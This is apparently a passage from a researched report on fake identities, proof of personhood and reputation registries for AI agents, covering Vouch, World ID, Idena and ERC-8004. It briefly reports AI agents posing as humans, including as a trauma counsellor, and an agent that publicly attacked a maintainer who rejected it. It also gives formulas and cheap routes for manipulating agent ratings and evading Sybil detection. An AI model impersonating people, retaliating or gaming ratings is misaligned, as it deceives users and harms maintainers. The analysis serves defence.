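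Some operators still let accounts age before using them. A Russian network targeting Hungary's election created pages months in advance, filled them with legitimate news and renamed them all just before its campaign. Meta also removed about 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that had done almost nothing. It believes fraudsters were storing them until they looked old enough to use. Having to wait did not prevent this, but a reliable check that a different person was behind each account would have. Meta spotted the accounts partly because many had names that no Hindi speaker could pronounce, a mistake a language model would not make.

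Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* offers evidence that agents are not yet producing personas in bulk. The contractor looked for inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. The number it found stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and the accounts posted half as often by the end. Operators seemed to be using AI to write better posts, and Cyber Security News reports that they reused old accounts instead of having agents open new ones. Both Meta and Two Six can count only the accounts they recognise, so the most convincing personas may be missing from their counts. Still, old accounts appear to have kept their value for these operators after AI made text very easy to produce.

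Whether any of this changes what people think is a separate matter, which DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, treats as unresolved.

### Invented events and disguised authors

One kind of fake history is a record of things that never happened. OpenAI investigated the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that was part of a Russia-linked operation. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and carried a large body of research. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some credited to the wrong author. Someone can expose such a record by spending an hour comparing it with outside sources. The institute also earned little standing. The operation spent around $6,400 on advertising on Meta's platforms, and its pages there had about 200 followers.

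An account can also earn standing through real, useful work by an author who isn't what they seem. All 23 of Kai Gritun's commits exist, and anyone can run the code. Jia Tan's early patches look harmless even in hindsight. Checking such a record more carefully doesn't help, because everything in it is true but it leaves out who did the work and why.

The Reddit comments combined real arguments with invented experience. The arguments changed some people's minds, and a reader who cared only about the argument lost nothing by not knowing its source. But a trauma counsellor's opinion on trauma carries extra weight because of years spent with patients, and the AI posing as a counsellor had never treated any.

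Useful work by an AI agent posing as a human is still evidence of competence, but such work no longer shows that its author is human. It is also only weak evidence of the commitment that a maintainer looks for before sharing control of a project. Kai Gritun's contributions to 22 projects may have taken its operator a few days of computing. Even real commitment never guaranteed good intentions, since Jia Tan worked persistently on XZ Utils in order to plant a backdoor.

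### How maintainers responded

Maintainers have to review every submission to know whether it's useful. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates that a popular open-source project used to get two or three reports of possible security bugs a week, and that some now receive hundreds at once. He estimates that each report takes two to eight hours, so a hundred would take one person five to twenty working weeks. Many senders can't answer follow-up questions.

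Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports he received in 2025 were legitimate. He closed the programme that paid for them, then reopened submissions a month later without the money. This makes a false report less profitable but no harder to produce, so it should deter people who want quick cash but not those who want a record of accepted reports. The 5% estimate also reflects the models of 2025. The security company Aisle has since used an agent to find three real flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library, and a blanket ban on AI-generated reports would turn away such findings.

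Some projects ban contributors who send bad AI reports, but a banned contributor can easily open another account. Others don't accept agents at all. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, turned an agent away for that reason, and it apparently published a blog post accusing him of ego and insecurity. It apologised the next day. The most drastic defence is to switch off pull requests entirely, which GitHub now lets projects do, as Geerling describes in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*.

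Mitchell Hashimoto, who makes the terminal program Ghostty, argued that AI had removed the natural barrier that let projects trust people by default. In February 2026 he released Vouch, which relies on personal endorsement instead (Willison 2026). Under Vouch, a stranger can't contribute until an existing contributor vouches for them, and contributors can also "denounce" someone, which blocks them. Each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds.

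Vouch excludes strangers by default, so someone who drops a denounced account and returns under a new name still has no access. This removes most of the benefit of whitewashing. An agent like Kai Gritun could no longer submit unrequested code to 95 projects in a few days, because it would first have to win over someone at each one. But it could write 95 polite introductions as easily as 95 patches, and Kai Gritun's email to Lawson was such an introduction.

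Vouch would not have stopped Jia Tan, because Collin himself would have vouched for Tan. People who vouch also risk little unless the project holds them responsible for those they bring in. Douceur's objection still applies, since one dishonest contributor with permission to vouch can admit others.

The endorsements are also starting to be combined across projects. In *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, the developer rosslazer merged projects' public lists into one score per user, giving more weight to vouches from projects with more GitHub stars. He then proposed letting projects use this data to approve contributors automatically. Projects would then rely on a score that depends partly on stars, which sell for as little as ten cents, instead of a direct vouch from someone who has worked with the contributor.

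There is little evidence yet on whether vouching works. Ghostty uses it to filter out poor AI-written submissions, which shows that one busy project finds it worthwhile. A fall in bad submissions would be easy to measure, but it would be harder to count the capable newcomers who gave up because they knew nobody who could vouch for them, since they leave no record in the project.

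## How well in-person and biometric checks limit each person to one identity

Vouching depends on members being careful about whom they recommend. Another way to limit fake accounts is to require people to be physically present, since software can write many introductions but can't produce human bodies. Proofs of personhood do this by giving one credential to each living person who turns up for a check, usually without recording a name.

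*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* describes an ideal scheme in which a person's first credential is free and any further one is infinitely expensive. No real scheme achieves this, so the price of each additional identity matters for in-person and biometric checks too.

### Pseudonym parties

Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, explains how public gatherings could hand out such credentials. At a pseudonym party, each attendee gets exactly one anonymous digital token, which expires at the next party, a week to a year later. Nobody shows identity papers. With a few hundred people, it works like this:

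1. Attendees gather in an enclosed space, such as the lobby of a concert hall, before a fixed deadline.
2. At the deadline, the organisers close the entrances.
3. Attendees leave the lobby one at a time. Each shows a code on their phone, and the organiser scans one code per person. Only the attendee holds the secret key that goes with it.
4. The organisers publish the list of codes. Anyone who watched or filmed the exit can check that the list is no longer than the queue was.

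Nobody can go through a pseudonym party twice, because the entrances stay shut until the event is over. Parties in other towns close their doors at the same moment, so nobody can attend two. This is the kind of simultaneous test that Douceur's result requires, and computing power doesn't help anyone pass it.

A single worldwide deadline would fall at 3 a.m. somewhere. Ford suggests either changing the hour from one party to the next or splitting the world into three regions of about eight time zones each. With three regions, a few determined people near the borders could collect two tokens.

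Dishonest organisers are a bigger worry, because they could invent attendees, or a whole event, and support the claim with AI-generated video. Ford proposes a secret lottery that sends volunteers from other towns to attend as ordinary guests and report afterwards. Organisers who wanted to fake an event would then have to bribe almost every stranger who showed up.

When someone uses a token on a website, the site receives a tag. The site can recognise the tag if the same token is used there again, but can't match it to the published list or to tags on other sites. A social network could then let people keep several accounts and still count their likes only once.

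Ford's case rests mostly on reasoning about the design. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) reviewed proof-of-personhood schemes in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* and found that a project of this kind at Ford's university had been inactive since 2018.

### Ford's case against money and social ties

Other schemes limit identities by money or social connections, and Ford argues that both favour the rich. Bitcoin gives participants influence in proportion to the computing work they do, and some other blockchains in proportion to the money they lock up. Anyone may join, but those who invest more get more influence. A few specialists with cheap electricity and the latest hardware now do most of Bitcoin's computing work.

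Several social schemes try to detect fakes by mapping who is connected to whom and searching for a cluster of accounts with many links to each other and few to everyone else. A faker can link fakes together freely, but has to persuade a real person to accept each outside link. Ford objects that many users accept almost any request, and that a faker can avoid forming a cluster by giving each fake its own real contacts. Some schemes require a deposit for each link. Like the entry fee in Friedman and Resnick's example, this favours the rich, because poorer people can't afford an amount that would deter a wealthy faker.

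People can also vouch only for what they have seen. Colleagues who have heard someone play the piano can confirm that the person plays well, but not that the person has no second account, because people routinely keep parts of their lives separate. Ford thinks they should be free to do so.

His objection to money matters most where each identity carries a vote. A marketplace buyer has less reason to mind that a rich seller can post a deposit more easily, as long as the deposit would cover the buyer's loss.

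### World ID and AgentKit

Pseudonym parties require people to keep meeting, but an iris check can take a single visit, because the system can compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. The best-known example is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* (the project's name before it became World) explains that a person downloads an app and finds an Orb, a ball-shaped camera that scans their irises and checks that they are human. The system keeps a code calculated from the iris, and the rule is one World ID per person. In March 2026, The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reported nearly 18 million verified people in more than 160 countries.

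Limiting each person to one identity is harder than unlocking a phone with a fingerprint, because a newcomer must be compared with everyone in the database instead of with one or a few stored prints. Ford gives error rates of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 for good biometric tests. At the better rate, a newcomer to a database of 18 million people would falsely match about 180 of them on one iris. If both irises had to match, and their errors were independent, only about one newcomer in 550 would have a false match. World's own error rate may be quite different. Such systems therefore need several measurements per person, and a larger database makes honest people more likely to be refused.

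The rule also depends on every scanning device being secure. Ford doubts that any hardware could resist a well-funded attacker with physical possession of it, and such an attacker might enrol people who don't exist. World expects that determined attackers may fool or compromise an Orb, according to its white paper, as quoted in *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024).

In March 2026 World released AgentKit, which lets a verified person delegate their World ID credential to AI agents. Snow (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that a person can register one or more agents under the same World ID. When an agent visits a compatible website, it can prove that a unique person is behind it without revealing who. AgentKit works with x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web requests with small, publicly recorded payments. Unchained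 reports a later version for people who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

Snow's example of the problem is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where 1.6 million agents registered within days and nobody could tell how many people were behind them. Charging a small fee slows down someone with a thousand agents, but doesn't reveal that one person runs them all. With AgentKit, a website could offer one free trial per person, or limit each person to ten requests a day, however many agents they run. The site could also refuse a person who had misbehaved, but it wouldn't know who that person was if it wanted to sue.

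### Selling and renting a verified identity

Even if the check works perfectly, a real person can pass it and give the credential to someone else. Gizmodo, citing the news site BlockBeats, reported that when World had about 1.7 million sign-ups, people in China, where it didn't operate, were buying credentials from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30.

Similar sales took place in Singapore, where migrant workers queued in a shopping mall to have their eyes scanned, apparently on the instructions of "agents". The Star's *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024) reports that one worker told the Straits Times each of them got about $45 in cash (probably Singapore dollars, or about US$34) for handing over the new account and its cryptocurrency. The credential alone may therefore have been worth less. Singapore Police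 Force (2024) announced five arrests that August and said three of the men had allegedly recruited people for third parties. The company told DL News that it had no connection with the people under investigation.

In April 2026 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT posted a screenshot of verified accounts on sale at a much lower price, from $0.50, according to Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*. The advertisement doesn't show that the accounts worked, or that their original owners had ever had an iris scan.

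If a credential does cost a faker roughly $30, that is about 300 times the average price of a British phone verification code, while an honest user only has to visit an Orb. The $30 would deter someone who expects to make $5 from each account, but not someone who expects to make $100.

The best evidence on rented identities comes from Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019 that in effect held pseudonym parties online. Every one to three weeks, all its members logged on at the same time and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. In each puzzle, they had to pick the order in which a set of pictures told a story. Bots failed at this during the period that Ohlhaver and colleagues studied, which ended in May 2022, and even a very quick person could manage only two accounts, or rarely three. Members who passed could earn cryptocurrency worth a median of $14 per round.

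Idena also tried to deter account sales by locking up 20% of each account's earnings. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw that money, which closed the account, so a buyer risked the seller keeping a copy of the key and emptying the account after the sale. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that this discouraged trading. Instead, operators paid people to take the test each round and kept control of the keys. A Russian operator had found more than 500 people willing to do this, an Indonesian one ran more than 1,400 paid accounts, and a video from an Egyptian one showed children taking part.

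By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and almost half of the rewards. The three largest controlled about 19% of accounts. Labour was cheap compared with the rewards. Paying someone for the 15 minutes a round took would cost an operator 18 cents at the study's estimate of the median Indonesian wage, $0.72 an hour.

Two of the three researchers held Idena's currency and one had founded the project, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure. They traced control through public transactions, such as many accounts in one group making the same kind of transfer at the same moment. They couldn't tell from these records whether the members were exploited or had knowingly hired someone to do the technical work. They inferred exploitation partly from the lack of public complaints, which is weak evidence. Either way, one operator was running many supposedly independent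 identities.

Idena put watermarks on the test images to warn hired test-takers, but this had little effect. In March 2021 it let operators declare their groups. Declaring a group lowered its operator's running costs but limited the group to one vote. The groups kept growing, and by May 2022 the large ones had 61% of accounts and 70% of rewards, but only 2.4% of votes.

Siddarth and colleagues had warned in 2020 that a market in identities, or hired test-takers, might undermine Idena. Their review covers seven schemes, five of which had members to count:

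| Scheme | What a newcomer needed | Members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idena | An invitation and a pass in the simultaneous puzzles | 4,012 |
| Duniter | Vouches from five members | 2,801 |
| Humanity DAO | A social media profile, a deposit and a vote by members | about 640 |
| BrightID | Connections to people close to a trusted starting group | 556 |
| Equality Protocol | Membership of certain blockchain organisations | 529 |

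Humanity DAO closed in January 2020 after repeated attacks, one of which made it too expensive for anyone new to join. Four of the seven schemes relied mainly on members vouching for each other, and the review found no evidence that vouching withstands several kinds of attack at once. One person can make real friends under different names in groups that don't overlap.

Kleros, an online dispute-resolution service, planned a scheme in which members would put down a deposit when they vouched for someone and lose it to whoever exposed that identity as fake. The deposit would give members a reason to vouch carefully, while Mitchell Hashimoto's Vouch leaves it to each project to provide one. It wouldn't stop people from renting out their identities, though, because the person in the video that Kleros asks for would be real and unique.

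### Whether a person exists and whether one is there now

A credential shows that a person once passed a check. After its secret key is stored on a computer, software can use it at any time without that person's knowledge. AgentKit allows this by design, since people delegate credentials to agents so the agents can act without them being present.

Other checks show that somebody is present now. Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* quotes Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, as saying that Face ID and Touch ID "require a human presence". The phone compares a face or finger with the one its owner stored and sends the website only confirmation of a match, so the website can't detect whether the same person has done this for fifty other accounts. A World ID does limit the number of accounts per person, but it doesn't show that the person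 is present.

Repeatedly checking that the enrolled person is there makes it more expensive to rent verified accounts, because that person has to be available each time. Suppose a check takes a minute and a faker pays people $5 an hour. One check a year would cost the faker about 8 cents per account, and daily checks would cost about $30 a year. Daily checks would also take each honest user about six hours a year. Idena used a less frequent version, a test that people had to retake every few weeks, and the operators who paid people to take it could easily afford the labour.

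Ford proposes a different remedy for bribery. Each attendee at a pseudonym party would go alone, without a phone, into a curtained booth where a machine prints one real token and several fakes. Only the attendee knows which is real. Attendees can sell a fake and keep the real one, so a buyer can't be sure a token is real. This suits online voting, where the buyer never learns whether a particular vote counted. It would work less well for opening accounts, because a buyer could try the token and see whether the site accepted it.

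### When platforms ask for proof

Most platforms don't check everyone. On 25 March 2026, for example, Reddit announced that it would label permitted automated accounts and ask some accounts to show that a person is behind them, according to PPC Land. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit's CEO, Steve Huffman, said these checks would be rare and would apply only to accounts that seemed "fishy", for example because they showed signs of automated posting. Reddit may restrict an account that fails.

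Reddit's verification methods at launch were Face ID and passkeys (login keys stored on a user's device), and it was also considering World ID. It doesn't favour government ID, although local age-verification laws may require it in places such as the UK and Australia, according to the press report quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). People may still post text that AI wrote for them.

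Reddit's rule leaves plenty of room for fake histories. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) points out that Reddit checks only accounts it suspects, and that the Zurich team's bots would have passed anyway because a researcher was behind each of them. Novaknown also found sellers asking 9.3 cents for a new Reddit account and 55.5 cents for one registered in 2022. A faker whose account fails the check can therefore replace it for less than a dollar, and one at the keyboard can pass by glancing at a phone. The rule mainly affects operators who run too many accounts to attend to each in person.

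Limits of one per person matter more where people compete for something scarce. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that World has developed a tool to keep bots from buying up concert tickets, and that the band Thirty Seconds to Mars will reserve some tickets for verified humans on its 2027 tour. A ticket tout would need to pay another verified person for each extra allocation, which may not be worthwhile for an ordinary seat.

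### Privacy and exclusion

People can't change their irises after a leak the way they can change a password. Ford argues that a one-per-person biometric scheme always needs a central way to compare a newcomer with everyone else, and that whatever holds those records becomes a target for criminals and foreign governments. World's defenders reply that it stores only the iris code, and that the cryptography lets people prove they are unique without sharing personal information. This reply addresses the worry that websites will learn who their users are better than it addresses Ford's worry about attacks on the central records. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, someone with stolen iris data who could also fool an Orb might get a victim's World ID reissued to themselves.

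World attracted users by offering them cryptocurrency, often in poorer countries. *Paying for Iris Scans* (Sherman 2025) reports that Brazil's data protection authority banned these payments on the grounds that they could interfere with free consent, especially for people in need. Kenya's High Court ruled that World's 2023 collection of biometric data there had been illegal, and Spain ordered the company to delete the iris data it had collected in Spain. Snow counts at least ten countries that have banned or investigated the project. Payment also attracts the people most likely to sell their credentials, so buyers who rely on the credentials have reason to object to it too.

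In June 2026 Tools for Humanity announced that it would start charging applications that use World ID and concentrate on the US, the UK, Germany, Japan and South Korea, while shrinking its operations in most other markets. Users still pay nothing, but people who live far from an Orb can't enrol. If websites start to require the credential, those people will be like newcomers with nobody to vouch for them. The company plans self-service Orbs, which might help if it puts them in enough places.

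Supporters of proof of personhood point out that official identity documents, the usual alternative, also exclude people. Siddarth and colleagues cite an estimate that these documents are a problem for 1.1 billion people. Pseudonym parties need no documents, payment or biometric data, and Ford suggests that attendees could even wear masks. But the parties exclude prisoners, people who can't travel and people who have to work at the appointed time. Ford proposes varying the schedule and letting absent workers use location tracking to prove where they are during the event, which would take away some of their privacy. Siddarth and colleagues say organisers could also use conferences and civic ceremonies that people already attend, although this would do little for people in remote places.

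In response to privacy objections, Reddit says it prefers outside tools that don't reveal a user's real-world identity to Reddit, or their username to the tool's provider, according to Neowin's *Reddit is considering using FaceID and passkeys to prove you're a human*. Huffman said the aim is to confirm that there is a person behind an account, "not who that person is".

### What a limit on identities leaves open

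Limiting each person to one identity makes a ban last, which is what Friedman and Resnick wanted from certified identifiers. The privacy protections narrow this benefit because, with Ford's tokens, sites cannot link their tags to each other's, so a cheat banned from one marketplace can start afresh on the next. If one fraud earns 400 and ten marketplaces accept the token, the same person can still make 4,000 by cheating once on each.

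Verified people can also have bad intentions from the start. If Jia Tan was one person, that person could have passed an iris scan or attended a pseudonym party before sending Lasse Collin the first patch. A check would have made the two complainers harder to fake, since a different person would have had to pass it for each account. But it would have given Collin no evidence about what Tan planned to do with access to the project.

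## What a public reputation registry for AI agents contains

A proof of personhood shows that someone exists but not how they behave, which ratings from earlier customers are supposed to show. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a public standard for collecting such ratings about AI agents. Its first draft came out in August 2025, and its registries went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. The registries are meant to help agents from different companies decide whether to deal with each other without a marketplace as an intermediary.

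### The three registries

A blockchain is a database that many computers hold in identical copies, so no single company controls it. Anyone can add an entry for a small fee, and nobody can delete it. People and programs write to it from addresses, or wallets, which work like account numbers. Software can create any number of wallets for free.

ERC-8004 defines three such databases. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file with its name, description and services. The owner can sell this identity. Singh (2026) notes in *What is ERC-8004?* that the ratings transfer with it, so a newcomer can buy a clean record, just as people buy old social media accounts.

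The Reputation Registry holds the ratings. Anyone with a wallet can rate any agent, even one they have never dealt with. A rating is a number with up to two labels for what it measures and an optional link to a longer review, which can include a receipt. The software's only restriction on who can rate is that an agent's owner, and anyone the owner has authorised to run it, can't rate it from their registered wallets. The owner can get around this by opening another wallet.

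Each user of the registry decides how to combine the ratings. The registry publishes no official score because, according to Singh, people who discussed the proposal worried that one would encourage gaming and monopoly.

The Validation Registry is for checking an agent's work. The agent names a validator, which examines a piece of work and scores it from 0 to 100. The validator might redo the task, with a stake it loses if it reports dishonestly, or rely on hardware that can prove which program ran. This third registry is not yet part of the official deployment.

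### What the registries held in May 2026

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
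| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment and no link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

Of the 173,473 registered agents, about 12,000 (7%) had a valid file listing a usable service. On Ethereum, 53% never had a file. BNB Smart Chain looks better on this measure, but more than half of its registrations use the same description of a trading agent.

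An empty registration may not be fake. Some platforms register identities in bulk for their users. One wallet associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and transferred all but 66 to separate addresses. Some owners may also be reserving a number for future use, although agents without a file on their first day seldom got one later.

A listed service may not work. ASPERN's *rating changes*, a page from a data company, reports a test of 2,088 agent hosts on 30 November 2026. Only 613 replied, 279 of them with the standard code for success. Some of the other replies may have been requests for payment, since a service that charges through x402 first answers with a "payment required" code.

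The ratings are hard to compare because reviewers use the number for different things. On Ethereum, ratings labelled "review" have a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, so some reviewers apparently scored out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 730 entries with values above 100 record revenue. An agent with one quality rating of 95 and one revenue entry of 1,600 would have an average of 847.5. The standard allows this so that one registry can store response times, earnings and opinions.

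Few ratings come with evidence that the reviewer used the agent. Across the three chains, 772 of about 155,000 ratings, or 0.5%, cite a payment. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had paid anyone by the method that x402 uses, and these reviewers wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The others may have paid in some other way or used a free service, so this doesn't prove that their reviews are invented, but a reader of the registry can't confirm that they were customers.

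For 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, average ratings on the two chains were uncorrelated, though they should roughly agree if they measured an agent's quality. Nearly all of these agents scored 90 to 100 on BNB Smart Chain, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. Reviewers may have been measuring different things, which could explain some of the mismatch.

### How few ratings it takes to move an average

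Suppose a buyer's software accepts agents with an average rating of at least 90. An agent has n ratings with an average of m, and its operator wants to raise the average to a target τ with one more rating. The new total has to be (n + 1)τ, and the existing ratings add up to nm, so the extra rating must be

v = (n + 1)τ − nm.

If an agent has ten ratings averaging 85, one new rating of 140 would raise its average to 90, since 11 × 90 − 10 × 85 = 140. The registry accepts a rating of 140 because its limits are −10³⁸ and 10³⁸.

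An attacker can also use the formula to lower an agent's average. The agent with the most ratings in the study had 1,552, with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. More honest ratings would not prevent this, because the attacker could enter a larger negative number.

A cap on ratings stops this attack. If nobody can give more than a maximum c, the number of top ratings needed is

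k = n(τ − m) ÷ (c − τ), rounded up.

If ratings are capped at 100, the same agent needs five new ratings of 100 to raise its average from 85 to 90. Its ten existing ratings are a total of 50 points below the target, and each new rating is 10 points above it. With a hundred existing ratings and the same average, the operator would need 50 new ones.

A competitor can pull a good agent below a high threshold, such as 90, with a single rating. If the agent has ten ratings averaging 95, one rating of 0 lowers its average to 86.4, and its operator then needs four ratings of 100 to bring it back to 90.

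Most agents in the registry have so few ratings that even the capped attack is easy. Xiong and colleagues applied the second formula to labels that seemed to use a 0 to 100 scale. The median agent on each chain needed one extra top rating to reach a threshold of 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. An attacker can submit all of these from one wallet, because the registry lets a wallet rate the same agent repeatedly. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

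Each rating costs only the blockchain's fee, which had a median of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The five ratings in the example would cost about 28 cents on Ethereum and just over a cent on Base. A fake GitHub star costs at least ten cents, enough to pay for about 37 ratings on Base.

Among agents on Base with at least one payment that the researchers could assign to them, the median agent had received $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median total is 259 times the cost of a rating, which is a rough guide to the incentive to cheat. The totals include only money sent directly to a wallet that belonged to a single agent, so agents' true income may be higher. However, a fake rating gains its buyer only the extra business it attracts. Few people would defraud customers for 70 cents, but the fee for a rating would be the same for an agent that handled $10,000.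 Raising the fee for everyone would also deter honest reviewers.

### Reviewers with the same source of money

A new wallet can't rate anyone until somebody sends it money for the fee. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for groups of reviewers that might share an operator. They found the first wallet to fund each reviewer, then the first wallet to fund that one, and so on. They flagged two reviewers as probable participants in a Sybil attack if this led back to the same wallet.

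| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Without the flagged ratings, 28,425 of the 34,461 rated agents, or 82%, would have no ratings left. On Base, reviewers in flagged groups wrote 92.6% of the ratings that cited a payment and the same share of those with no evidence. The registry doesn't check payment receipts, so a reviewer can enter anything.

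Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, and by 15.9 points for Ethereum agents that offered a service. This looks like operators promoting agents they wanted people to hire. Flagged ratings lowered the median score by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed it on Base.

On BNB Smart Chain, one wallet funded 20 reviewers, who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings on that chain. Almost three quarters of their ratings gave a score of exactly 70, an odd choice for someone promoting an agent, so promotion is not the only explanation. The ratings could also come from an automated testing service or from a project trying to make the registry look busy. In any of these cases, one operator probably controlled all 20 reviewers.

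The method can flag innocent people. Newcomers to a blockchain often get their first coins from an exchange, which may pay thousands of unrelated customers from the same wallet. Xiong and colleagues ignored shared funders that were contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), because many strangers may use the same contract. But exchanges generally pay from ordinary wallets, so their customers could still be linked. A company that pays the first fees for its users would also make them look like one group. Following the money back through several wallets makes accidental links more likely.

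The method can also miss fakes. An operator can fund the wallets separately through different exchanges, buy wallets that strangers have already used, or pay real people to leave ratings. Sending the money through a contract also avoids detection, because the method doesn't count contracts as shared funders. When Xiong and colleagues traced such payments by hand, they found an operator on Base who had funded 80 reviewer wallets through one contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 did nothing afterwards. At the median fee, all 800 ratings would have cost about $2.16.

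Some later counts don't depend on guessing who funded whom. In late November 2026, ASPERN's page listed 911,582 ratings across a wider set of blockchains, and ten wallets had written 34% of them. Of the 236,802 rated agents, 92% had only one reviewer. A single review from a stranger is weak evidence, even if it is honest. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis of Ethereum data up to June 2026, found that registered agents rarely rated each other.

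### Choosing whose ratings to count

The standard's designers knew that strangers could flood the registry with ratings, so they made readers choose whose ratings count. Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a copy of the registry's code with its documentation, explains that a program asking for an agent's average must supply a list of reviewers, and the registry averages only their ratings.

If a buyer has a list of 50 reviewers it trusts, the five fake ratings in the earlier example don't affect the average of the trusted ratings, which stays at 85. But the registry doesn't help the buyer compile that list. A program can satisfy the rule by requesting the names of everyone who has rated the agent and submitting them all, but that includes the fake ratings again. If the program lists only reviewers it has reason to trust, it will often find that none of them has rated the agent it is considering.

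The designers expected other companies to rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues report that this rating layer doesn't exist yet. They mention one service, Helixa, that calculates its own score for agents on Base, but only Helixa's users benefit. CryptoSlate points out that whoever runs the best filters could become a new gatekeeper. That would bring back the central authority the registry was meant to make unnecessary.

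Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard give each label a fixed unit and range, and that the registry reject numbers outside it. This would rule out ratings of 140 or −155,000, so attackers would need as many ratings as the capped formula gives. They also recommend using a median or a trimmed average, which ignores the most extreme ratings. If the agent in the example had ten ratings of 85, its operator would need ten ratings of 100 to lift the median to at least 90, compared with five for the mean. On Base, the ten would still cost less than three cents.

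Limiting the influence of each group of wallets with a common funder, and extending the ban on rating one's own agent to the owner's whole group, would do more to make fake reviews expensive. An attacker would then need an independent source of money for each fake reviewer. However, mistakes in grouping wallets would also affect the rule. For example, customers of the same exchange might have to share one reviewer's influence.

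They would also like each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify, or at least for the registry to show how many ratings have such evidence. They also propose making influence more expensive as more money depends on the score, for example by requiring a stake or giving more weight to larger customers. For the Identity Registry, they want one agreed test of whether an agent is live, so that directories can hide empty entries. They haven't tested these changes, and they say future work should examine the effect on new agents, which have no customers yet to vouch for them.

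### Changes to the standard

Earlier drafts had two restrictions that the current software lacks. The first draft, by De Rossi and colleagues, required an agent to authorise a customer before the customer could rate it. A later 2025 draft on Ethereum's standards website kept a form of this requirement and also limited scores to between 0 and 100, which would have prevented anyone from moving an average to any value they chose with one rating.

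Dropping the permission requirement is a less obvious loss. Requiring permission would have stopped a competitor from attacking an agent with bad ratings from unknown wallets. But an operator could have authorised its own wallets, and might have refused permission to customers who seemed likely to complain. Even according to the later draft, permission only partly reduces spam. The current rule makes it easier for everyone to leave reviews, whether or not they are real customers.

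In September 2026, Singh described the standard as still a draft that could change again. Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the Ethereum team and revised their study in response, but the October version still presents its recommendations as proposals for a future revision.

The Validation Registry has been delayed since the start. At the January launch it was still "under technical due diligence", according to Live Bitcoin News. Xiong and colleagues found no working copy on the main networks during their study, and in September Singh wrote that the developers had withdrawn it for rework. In *ERC-8004*, the standard's official discussion thread, contributors were still debating mid-year what a validator's answer should certify. One participant, who ran a service that judges whether a proposed action is wise, argued that readers must be able to tell such opinions from proof that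 a program ran correctly, since both would appear as a number up to 100.

A proposed extension, *ERC-8294*, would replace the single validator with a group, because an agent could bribe or collude with a single validator. A group is harder to corrupt only if its members are independent, so the extension, like the ratings, would have difficulty showing that different wallets belong to different parties. For now, Singh advises teams that need an agent's work checked to arrange the check with a specific provider.

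## Ratings built on money spent or put at risk

Capping scores and taking medians would make the ERC-8004 registry more expensive to manipulate, but Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no "symmetric" formula can be immune to fake accounts. Such a formula looks only at who rated or paid whom, so renaming the accounts doesn't change any scores. The theorem holds even if an attacker can add only one fake account (Loiseau, 2016, *Network Economics* lecture slides).

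An attacker could copy the whole network by creating one fake account for every real one and one fake rating for every real rating. The copy has the same shape as the original, so a symmetric formula must give each fake account the same score as its real twin, and the fake twin of the top-rated account ties for first place. On the blockchain Base, where a rating costs a median of 0.27 cents, copying all 122,798 ratings in the registry would cost about $330, plus the fees for registering the fake agents.

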